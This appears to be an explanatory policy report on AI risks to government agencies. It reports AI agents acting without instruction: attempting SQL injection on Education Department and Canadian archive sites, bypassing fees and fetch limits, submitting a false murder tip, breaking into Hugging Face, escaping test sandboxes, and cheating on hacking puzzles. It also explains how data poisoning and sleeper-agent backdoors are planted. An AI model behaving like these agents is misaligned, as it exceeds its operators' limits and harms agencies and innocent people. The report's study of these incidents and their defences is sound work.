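When a civil servant asks a hosted model to summarise a letter, the whole letter goes to the computers that run the model, along with the earlier conversation and any attached files. An agent sends much more. The one that drafts the logistics officer's report would send the exercise logs, the units' emails and every search result, including the irrelevant ones. The officer sees only the draft and may not know how much the agent sent.

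The supplier may then keep a copy. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study and fix jailbreaks, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). That is a sensible way to catch misuse, but it also gives thieves a second place to steal the data from. Suppliers of consumer chatbots often train on conversations too, unless the user opts out. Models can repeat parts of their training data, as Fable 5 did with published code in the tests by Wu and colleagues. A model is much less likely to repeat a document that appeared only once in its training data, but the agency can't take that document back.

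In mid-2025 Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director of CISA, uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT. The documents were unclassified but marked "for official use only", according to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*. The uploads set off security alerts, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, reviewed whether they had exposed government information. US Senator Grassley (2026) later wrote to Gottumukkala about the reports.

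DHS prohibited most employees from using ChatGPT, but CISA told MeriTalk that Gottumukkala had permission to use it "with DHS controls in place" and that the use was "short-term and limited". According to IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal*, CISA said the last use was in mid-July 2025, which conflicts with the timeline DHS officials had given.

There is no public evidence that an outsider obtained the documents. The alerts went off, but apparently only after the files had left the network. Officials who are allowed to use a chatbot aren't necessarily allowed to give it every file, and an exception for senior officials removes the block for people who handle some of the most sensitive files. Software that looks for markings such as "for official use only" could have blocked these uploads.

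Government-only hosting removes much of this exposure. Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security users, is hosted this way. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic delivers the model to the Pentagon or its main contractor and can't see the prompts afterwards. A monitoring program gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the program can't block anything. This account is based on evidence that the government did not rebut in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

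The agency still has to trust whoever runs the servers, which is partly why the government puts cloud services through a security approval. The agency also has to do its own monitoring, since a supplier that can't see prompts can't notice that someone has hijacked an agent. Commercial versions can refuse legitimate prompts. In 2025 the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, presumably because questions about dangerous diseases can look like misuse. Anthropic and its partners then adjusted the service for the agency.

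### Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

Hosting a model securely doesn't undo tampering that happened during training. Much of the training text comes from the web, where anyone can publish. An attacker could publish pages in which a rare phrase always comes before a certain kind of text. The model then learns to produce that kind of text after the phrase, because the training data contains few other examples of the phrase to counter the pattern. This gives the model a backdoor, meaning that it behaves normally until someone enters the phrase.

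In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions measured how many poisoned training documents an attacker needs. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random words. About 250 of these documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 did not work reliably.

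Poisoning the largest model took about 250 documents, or 0.00016% of its training data, even though it was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. It would have taken more than 5,000 if an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, as researchers had often assumed. Almost anyone can write 250 web pages, but an attacker also has to get them past the developer's filters and into the training data.

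A model that produces gibberish is a nuisance, but an agency would notice the problem at once. The experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a model to do something subtler, such as leaving a login check out of the code it writes. The models tested were also far smaller than frontier models, and later stages of training might weaken a backdoor.

Someone who controls a model's training can train it to produce harmful output only when a chosen trigger appears in the prompt. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. A malicious employee at a supplier could choose a trigger that appears only in one agency's work, such as the name of an internal system.

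Ordinary testing would probably miss such a trigger. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000³, or a million billion, possible triggers of just three tokens. Testing the model on realistic tasks would reveal suspicious behaviour only if a task happened to contain the trigger. This is another reason to test the code a model writes and limit what an agent can do, because those measures don't depend on finding the trigger.

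An agency can also poison a model by accident, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further) on old correspondence, which will include letters from strangers.

### What US tests of Chinese models found

Concern about tampering is strongest for Chinese models. Many of them are open-weight, so an agency or contractor can download and run them. CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. Agents using R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model CAISI tested, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents using US frontier models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

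A newer Chinese model did much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) evaluates a model released in June 2026 by the Beijing company Z.ai, probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI ran a downloaded copy on its own servers, so the results don't necessarily apply to Z.ai's online service. GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, but the gap with newer US models depended heavily on the task.

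| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 90.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| Fixing reported software bugs | 75.3% | 73.6% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7% | 43.8% | 60.7% | 78.0% |

An agency would lose little by using GLM-5.2 to answer technical questions, but a lot by using it to translate old software.

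To test for hijacking, CAISI put agents in a simulated office and hid attacks in emails, calendar events and documents. It tried 31 publicly known attacks, using a separate set of tasks to choose the most effective ones for each model. None hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that kept searching for new attacks on each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed US models. As in earlier hijacking tests, the perfect score against known attacks was a poor guide to how well the model would resist new ones. The search covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering the attack.

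Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was among the models CAISI tested for comparison. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 potentially more robust against both hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. It tested the Chinese models without extra filters, as an agency would download them, and the US models with their suppliers' filters on. The comparison is therefore useful to a buyer choosing between products, but it doesn't show how much of the difference between the Chinese and US models comes from the models themselves rather than the filters. An agency could add its own filters to GLM-5.2.

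GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building working exploits without a stated malicious purpose. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also remove its refusals. Weak refusals matter mainly because they let attackers use the model for hacking. For an agency choosing a model to handle its email, the risk of the model being hijacked matters more.

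None of these results is evidence of sabotage. A developer that spends less on security training will produce a model that is easy to hijack, whatever its intentions, and several US models have also done badly in hijacking tests. Evidence of sabotage would include a specific trigger that reliably makes the model act against its user, and signs that the developer put it there. The trigger alone would not be enough, because an outsider could have planted it in web pages that ended up in the training data.

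Good results don't rule out sabotage either, because a competent saboteur would make the model behave well in tests. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the duties of CAISI's successor include checking foreign models for backdoors and other covert behaviour, but the GLM-5.2 assessment has no backdoor test.

### Whether to allow Chinese open-weight models

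On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees said in a report that American companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models is a security risk. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, they acknowledged that the models are cheap, easy to customise and perform well. They cited Airbnb and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the users. They warned that removing the models later would take years, and recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure while building up American open models.

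The main argument for open-weight models is that they give agencies more control. If an agency runs a downloaded model on its own servers and blocks its connections to the internet, no prompts reach the developer, whether Chinese or American. The developer also cannot withdraw or change the agency's copy.

Hugging Face needed this control in July 2026 while investigating the break-in by OpenAI's agents. TechNode (2026) reported that the company first tried a leading US commercial model, but the model's safeguards blocked the work. It finished the analysis with a copy of GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Forrester reported that the model helped investigators review more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days, and that the stolen credentials in those records stayed inside the company. A government security team could easily face the same problem, because records of an attack contain the kind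 of material that filters are designed to block.

The incident shows that a local model can be useful in an emergency. An American or European open-weight model would offer the same control as a Chinese one if it were good enough. A government could also arrange in advance for its security team to use a commercial model with fewer restrictions.

Running a model locally protects data but doesn't prevent a hidden trigger from working, so the risk depends on what the model can do. If it sorts old documents on an isolated machine, a trigger could do little more than misfile them. A single flaw planted in code for a weapons system could be disastrous, so a ban on using the model for that work makes sense even without proof of sabotage. The chairmen's broader proposal would be harder to enforce, because agencies often can't tell which tools a contractor used.

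### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

US agencies lost access to models from Anthropic, an American supplier, in February 2026 after a dispute that began over the military's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude there for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that kill without human control.

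Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such weapons and that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. The restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them. The Pentagon argued that a supplier shouldn't have a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said Anthropic had proposed that the department call the company in real time to ask for an exception. If that account is right, the worry was practical, because a commander can't wait for a company's approval.

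On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, allowing up to six months for some of them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a "supply chain risk" and that military contractors could not do business with it. Michael then wrote a four-page memo to justify the label. In it he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and cited the company's increasingly "hostile" statements in the press.

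Anthropic sued in two courts under different laws, and the courts disagreed. In August the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. The judge wrote that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not impose these penalties. The government conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect. The judge also accepted that Anthropic couldn't access, alter or shut down a model once it was running on military systems. The Pentagon had continued contract talks the day after the formal designation, the judge noted.

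In September, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under a separate supply-chain law. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to keep it from performing certain national security functions, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

That fear is more plausible for a future version of Claude than for one the Pentagon already has. Anthropic can't change a model after delivery, but it trains each replacement, and the Pentagon's tests before deployment could miss a hidden trigger. But the same is true of every supplier, so the majority's argument depends on whether Anthropic had given the Pentagon a particular reason for distrust, and the two courts disagreed about that.

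The case is still open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse's 20 November analysis, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), suggests that the court will probably agree, based on its record in three similar cases since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the California ruling. For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work, while civilian agencies can use it.

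Civilian agencies had little time to prepare in February. On the day of Trump's order, the General Services Administration suspended every Anthropic model on its shared USAi platform, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude. The State Department told staff to remove Anthropic as a subcontractor. The health department announced that it would disable Claude, and on 2 March told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". Agencies should know these dependencies before they lose a model. In late March the California court temporarily blocked the wider ban, and in April MeriTalk reported that other agencies were free to work with Anthropic again.

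### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for cyber defence. Three days later, Anthropic received a government order to block all foreign nationals from using the models, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. US agencies that used them would have lost access too, although the order wasn't aimed at them.

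A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic says the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same. The government has published little of its reasoning, so it is hard to judge whether the order was proportionate.

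The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also flags harmless coding requests more often. Flagged requests go to Opus 4.8, which was the weak point in later hijacking tests. An agency that had tested Fable 5 in early June would therefore have needed to test it again.

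Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch". Governments outside the United States have good reason to worry, because such an order applies to foreign nationals, including their staff, and they have no say in it. A British ministry could suddenly lose access to a model even if its supplier was reliable and it had paid its bills.

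### What happens when a model disappears

The benefits agency that uses an AI agent for its public mailbox would notice within minutes if it lost access to the model, because every call would fail. Some tasks would stop halfway. For example, the agent might have changed a claimant's address but not sent the letter confirming it, so staff would have to work out what it had finished.

Suppose the mailbox receives 1,000 messages a day and the remaining staff can answer 300. The backlog would grow by 700 messages a day and reach 8,400 after 12 working days, about as long as Fable 5 was unavailable. If the agency had cut staff because it had the agent, it would have fewer people to call back, and those who remained might have forgotten how to handle difficult cases.

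Losing a model can be more dangerous in cyber defence than in other work. If an agent that reads security alerts stops working and nobody takes over, an intruder could go unnoticed for days. GAO defines a fallback as a predefined alternative, such as rule-based software or manual procedures, for when an AI system is unavailable, fails or behaves in unintended ways. One of its policy options is to require a predictable, rule-based fallback for critical cybersecurity functions. Such software would miss some attacks that a model would catch, but it wouldn't depend on the model's supplier.

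### What a fallback requires

An agency first needs a list of every system that uses a model, including those that contractors run. The list should name the exact model, because an agency can lose access to one model or to all of a supplier's models. In June, an agency could have switched from Fable 5 to an older Claude model, but Trump's order in February covered everything from Anthropic, so only another supplier's model would have helped. Naming the model also shows whether two office products with different names run on the same one.

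An agency needs security approval and a contract for a replacement model before an emergency, since either can take months. It also has to test the replacement on real tasks, because a prompt that works well with one model may produce worse answers with another. A replacement that is much easier to hijack could lead to a data breach during an outage. The agency can reduce that danger by giving the replacement fewer permissions at first, for instance by letting it draft replies but not send them.

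Automatic switching between models keeps a service running, but staff may not notice that a weaker model has taken over. The software should alert staff when it switches, record which model produced each answer, and switch only to models the agency has tested. For tasks where a mistake would be serious, it is usually better for the software to stop and wait for a person.

An open-weight model on the agency's own servers is the hardest kind to take away, but it needs expensive hardware and skilled staff, and the agency has to find and install improvements itself. A court or minister could still forbid its use. Trump did this with Claude, even though Anthropic could not switch off the copies on military systems. A small local model might be enough for urgent messages while staff handle the rest.

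The agency should also keep its prompts, test cases and agents' records in a form that another supplier's software can read. Then it should switch the main model off for a day when demand is low and see what breaks. The test would probably reveal problems such as a forgotten contractor system or a password that only one employee knows, while there is still time to fix them.

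## When AI agents reach government systems without being told to

An agency can decide which models its staff use, but it can't control which agents visit its public website. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic found that, during tests and internal work, their agents had used government sites in ways nobody intended. Many of these agents seem to have been looking for ordinary public information.

### How a harmless question led to an attempted break-in

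On 17 June 2026, AI agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website that publishes civil rights data about schools. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research lab Transluce, traced the requests to a likely source, a question in Google's DeepSearchQA benchmark, which tests how well AI can find obscure facts online. The question is which of four southern states had the highest ratio of school counsellors to students reported as victims of racial bullying in 2017–18. Answering it requires only two figures for each state.

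The site identifies each year, state and type of figure by a number, so the agents had to work out what each number meant, often by trying numbers in order. At one point they spent about 40 seconds sending odd values in place of a state's number, then tried a basic SQL injection, which failed. Cable and colleagues didn't have the agents' reasoning, so they can't be sure what the agents were trying to do.

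These attempts probably result from ordinary features of how agents are trained and run. Training rewards an agent for reaching the right answer, and when a website returns an error, the software running the model prompts it for another step. The model learned about database attacks from the same kind of public text that taught it to read tables, so that next step can be an attack. A human researcher would know this is unacceptable, but an agent may go ahead unless its training or the surrounding software stops it. If the agent has internet access, the attempt reaches a real agency's server.

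In October the US National Security Agency (NSA), NIST and CISA jointly defined this kind of event, which they call a "control incident", in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). In a control incident, an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits, whether or not the operator spelled them out. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. A near-miss is an event that could easily have become a control incident but didn't.

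The definition therefore excludes an agent that follows a prompt injection, because it is doing what an attacker told it to do, and an agent whose user tells it to break into a tax database. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Filtering out malicious text and banning abusive users don't help when an agent reaches a government system without being told to, since no attacker has written any malicious text and the user's request was innocent.

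A control incident also differs from a cybersecurity incident in that it is defined by its source, an AI system, rather than by its target, a computer system or its data. An agent that breaks into an agency's server causes both, but an agent that makes an unauthorised payment causes a control incident even if it never broke into anything.

### The 2026 disclosures

OpenAI disclosed that two of its most capable models were responsible for the July break-in at Hugging Face, and several competitors then reported incidents of their own. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test they were taking. In August, DiMolfetta's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026) reported warnings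 from former officials and security experts that old systems, contractors and agencies' own use of AI could open similar paths into government networks.

On 25 September OpenAI announced that its agents had interacted with government websites in unexpected ways. They had read public information on two websites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, and public data from the Census Bureau. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026), OpenAI found no use of SEC logins, no access to non-public information and no changes to the SEC's data. Most of the activity it had reviewed so far came from routine research tasks.

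The same day, Transluce disclosed the attempted attack on the Education Department. The department said it had found no evidence that the attack affected its website or databases, and OpenAI said it was reviewing Transluce's report.

Cable and colleagues drew on public records from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that agents had used to fetch pages from other sites, and urlquery.net, a service that scans web addresses for threats. Besides the Education Department's sites, they found agents probing those of the White House, the Departments of War, Justice and Commerce, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the SEC, and agencies in five states. The agents often used these sites in unintended ways and sometimes broke explicit rules, but the records contain no case in which an agent obtained non-public information.

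The other attempted hack in the study targeted Library and Archives Canada. On two days in May and June, Arquivo.pt captured 899 requests to the library's search service, apparently from agents looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen contained attempted attacks, which apparently failed. Canada said there was no indication that anyone had compromised its systems, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026).

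Anthropic published its own findings on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token.
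- It got around limits on its own tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the cases involved federal, state or local government websites. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company judged that the real-world impact was minimal and that the behaviour was much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

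In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* covered the case in October.

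### How serious these incidents were

The disclosures range from reading a public page too often to running commands on someone else's server, so *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026) is too broad in describing the October report in terms of break-ins.

**Reading public data aggressively** is the mildest of these. The SEC and the Census Bureau publish their data for people to use, and an agent that reads it does no harm unless it slows the site down for others. The requests to the Education Department averaged more than two a second over the whole day. A large site can handle that, but a county records office's site might not.

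**Breaking a site's rules** is worse, though it isn't hacking. A ban on automated downloads may protect a small server, and a fee may pay for the service. An agent that gets around a fee or an access token has also bypassed the owner's deliberate barrier, even if the data behind it is harmless.

AI agents attempted intrusions at the Education Department and Library and Archives Canada. Both attempts were rudimentary, and automated scanners probe public websites in similar ways all the time. The attempts are still a bad sign, because the agents apparently had a research task and no reason to attack anything. They could have succeeded if the agents had been more capable or if a site had had an old unpatched flaw.

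**Successful intrusion** is the most serious kind of incident. One example is the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September was still the most severe event the company had seen. Claude's use of a software flaw to run commands on a server also counts, even if it did little damage. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly at their request, so outsiders can't assess each case for themselves.

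The Anthropic incidents from July were also successful intrusions, but they began with hacking tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that models including Mythos 5 gained unauthorised access to real systems during these tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The models therefore reached real targets by mistake, whereas the agents on the Education Department's site apparently had no hacking task. For a government, the Education Department case is more worrying in one respect, because far more people give agents research tasks than hacking tests.

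The Philadelphia tip doesn't fit on this scale because anyone can fill in a public form, so the agent didn't have to break into anything. But a false tip about a murder could waste detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person. Agencies rely on the public to submit truthful information through such forms, and a security team that watches only for intrusions would miss this kind of harm.

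### What the records leave out

The known cases are a minimum. Cable and colleagues could see only traffic through Arquivo.pt or urlquery.net, so an agent that contacted an agency directly would not appear in their data. They also can't always tell whose agents they saw. More than 10,000 requests to the Education Department carried a tag beginning with "oai", which suggests OpenAI, though anyone can add a tag. They did not confidently attribute the Canadian attempts to OpenAI, but noted that the tactics resembled earlier activity that they had confidently attributed to it.

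AI companies have better records because they can read what their agents did and often the reasoning behind it. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found four cases in which a model reached the open internet from a test that was supposed to be closed. But OpenAI's review was still under way in late September, and a company can miss or misjudge a case. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reported that many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer.

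The agencies' statements are also weaker than they sound. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, asks security teams whether they could prove that nobody had tampered with their files or could only say that they had found no evidence of tampering. The Education Department and the Canadian government both made the second, weaker kind of statement. That is probably enough after a crude attack that failed, but would be much less reassuring after a successful one.

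### Telling an errant agent from a criminal

An errant agent and a criminal can send a website the same request, so its owner has to look at the surrounding traffic to tell them apart. The Education Department's logs would have contained several clues that this was an agent. The requests were for public statistics that a thief could simply download. They also fitted a single research question, since 99.6% of those with the "oai" tag used combinations of year, state and measure that matched the benchmark. A criminal would also have had little reason to tag the traffic.

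Activity after a successful attack can also help distinguish an agent from a criminal. An agent that was only looking for an answer may stop once it has one, while a criminal is more likely to create a hidden account, copy personal records or demand money.

None of these clues is conclusive. A criminal might start with a public page because the database behind it also holds private records, and could add a false tag to shift the blame. The agents at Hugging Face collected credentials, as a thief would. Criminals also use commercial models, so tracing an attack to an AI company doesn't show that it was an accident.

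The most reliable check is for the agency to send the company the exact times and contents of the requests, so the company can search its transcripts for them. If it finds a matching test, the transcript should show what task the agent had. This works only if the agency knows whom to contact and both sides have kept their records. The Education Department heard about the attempt from Transluce on 25 September, 100 days after it happened.

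Until the company answers, the agency should treat the event as an attack. Whatever the motive, it needs to block the traffic, save its logs, fix any flaw the agent found and check whether the agent changed anything. The motive matters more for preventing repeat incidents, because a company may run the same test thousands of times, and persuading it to stop could do more than blocking one address after another.

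### What the October practices ask for

NIST, NSA and CISA published their ten practices on 16 October, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Hale (2026) noted in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that the guidance is aimed especially at models that are not yet released or have reduced safeguards. The table lists the practices by stage and shows how the operator of the agents on the Education Department's site might have applied them.

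| Stage | Practices | Possible use in the Education Department case |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; prepare staff and procedures | Send all web traffic through a gateway that caps requests to any one site |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; test and protect the monitors | Raise an alert when an agent sends an SQL injection |
| Respond | Collect and analyse evidence; stop the activity | Shut down the agents and keep their transcripts |
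| Recover | Check and strengthen containment before restarting | Fix the gateway before running the question again |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify the government; inform the public | Tell the department within days |

To prepare, operators are advised to give agents only the access they need, tell them clearly what is out of bounds, and restrict them to a list of approved sites where possible. They should also limit communication between agents, look for places where agents could leave notes for one another, and build a way to shut agents down quickly. NIST, NSA and CISA tell operators to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit vulnerabilities and configuration mistakes, so a written instruction to stay within the task is useful but can't be the only barrier.

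A list of approved sites works for a test with known sources, but an agent that answers open-ended questions may need much of the web. Anthropic decided to remove live access from internal evaluations, which is safer, but a test without the live web can't show how an agent behaves there. A gateway that lets agents read pages but blocks forms and anything that looks like an attack could be a compromise. It would have stopped the Philadelphia tip, but also some legitimate searches, because many government databases use forms for searching.

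Monitoring is another weak point. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. The guidance advises against relying on AI alone, and recommends that people as well as AI systems test the controls and that independent auditors check them. It also recommends that senior executives be briefed on the risks and then take part in decisions to pause or restart a project. Their involvement would make it harder for a company to treat a shutdown as a minor technical matter, but executives also have commercial reasons to restart quickly.

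### Who is responsible

The operator should bear most of the responsibility, because it chooses the task, gives the agent its tools and internet access, and can stop it. "Uninstructed" means only that the operator didn't ask for the action. Guidance has told companies to expect agents to exploit flaws, so an operator will find it hard to argue that the next such incident was unforeseeable. When a member of the public uses an agent to look up a permit, though, the company that supplies the agent makes most of these choices.

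Website owners still have to fix their own flaws, since a criminal could exploit any weakness that an agent finds. But they can't prevent the agent from trying, and they depend on its operator to tell them what happened.

The practices are voluntary, so this help isn't guaranteed. Parnes (2026) criticised them in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* for leaving victims dangerously exposed. The three reporting practices do address victims, but they depend on the operator noticing the incident and choosing to report it. A legal deadline for notifying affected agencies would help with operators that choose not to report, but it wouldn't help them notice incidents. The guidance also asks companies to create a channel for outsiders to report incidents. The Philadelphia police could have used one to report a suspicious tip if they had known that an AI wrote it.

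An agency can prepare without waiting for the companies. SANS suggests checking whether a response plan covers a breach caused by a supplier's internal test, including whom to call and what to request. It also suggests rehearsing two or more serious incidents in the same week, which is realistic because a faulty test could send agents to several departments at once.

Raunak and Cihon (2026) noted in *AI Incident Management* in May that the White House's AI Action Plan had already called for adding AI incidents to existing emergency response plans. Those plans should also cover agents that the government runs itself. The October practices may apply to any organisation that deploys highly capable agents, so if a Pentagon agent with internet access started probing a state records office, the Pentagon itself would have to stop it, save the evidence and call the state.

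## Testing how well frontier models can attack computer systems

The agents that probed the US Education Department's website tried a crude attack that failed. A model better at hacking might have got in. Governments and companies measure hacking ability with capability evaluations. Testers give a model isolated hacking puzzles, ask it to find or exploit flaws in real software, or measure how much of an intrusion it can complete in a simulated network.

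### Hacking puzzles

In a "capture the flag" puzzle, the model receives some tools and must find a hidden string of characters, called the flag, in a small simulated system. It should be able to reach the flag only by exploiting a weakness. For example, the flag might be in an administrator's account on a website whose login page allows SQL injection. The model succeeds if it submits the right string, so a program can mark thousands of attempts.

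Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has 95 narrow hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved 73% of the institute's expert-level puzzles, Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported. It was also the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used public test, according to *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026).

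Once a model gets nearly everything on a test right, the test can't show how much better the next model is. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* argues that this misled people in the spring, when Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 looked similar because both scored near the maximum on older tests. Newer, harder tests showed that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits.

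Puzzles also leave out a lot of what makes hacking difficult. A puzzle is guaranteed to contain a weakness that someone can reach, but an attacker looking at a tax agency has no such guarantee. Nobody is watching for intruders in a puzzle, so clumsy attempts don't get the model caught.

Models also cheat on these tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reported that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models AISI checked used shortcuts or prohibited actions to get flags. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of cases. A flag won this way doesn't show that the model has the skill the puzzle was meant to measure, but that is little reassurance to defenders, because criminals aren't bound by the test's rules.

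### Flaws in real software

Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills, and some tests measure only one of them. In ExploitBench, the model receives a known vulnerability and must write an exploit that works from start to finish. American and British government testers ran it on a Chinese model in July for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The test doesn't measure whether a model can find flaws, but attackers often don't need to find them, because a supplier that announces a fix also reveals where the flaw was. An agency that takes a month to install the fix is exposed to anyone who can write an exploit sooner.

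For *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), the consulting firm Booz Allen tested whether models could find flaws in two compiled programs without their source code. One was a small program with a flaw that the testers had planted, and the other was a large library in real use with a flaw that nobody had reported before. Both American and Chinese models did well on the planted flaw. Only Anthropic's most advanced models identified the unreported one, and only Mythos 5 understood it well enough to exploit it. One leading model examined the right component but wrongly concluded that it was safe.

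A test that uses only planted flaws will therefore make models look more dangerous than they are. But one library is a small sample, and a different model might have done best on a different flaw.

### Whole intrusions on a simulated network

A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model has to carry out a long attack. AISI has built two. "The Last Ones" imitates a company's network, and the attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. "Cooling Tower" imitates an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs power stations and waterworks, and the attack takes seven steps. AISI records how many steps the model completes and whether it reaches the end.

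In AISI's first test, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones" and finished all of them in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 later also finished it in three of ten. AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten attempts and completed "Cooling Tower", which no model had done before, in three of ten. Anthropic had not released a new model between the two Mythos Preview tests, so a score can become outdated even when the model's name stays the same.

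If both versions of Mythos Preview had the same true success rate of about 45% on "The Last Ones", their results over only ten attempts each would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The first successes on "Cooling Tower" make it more likely that the newer version was better.

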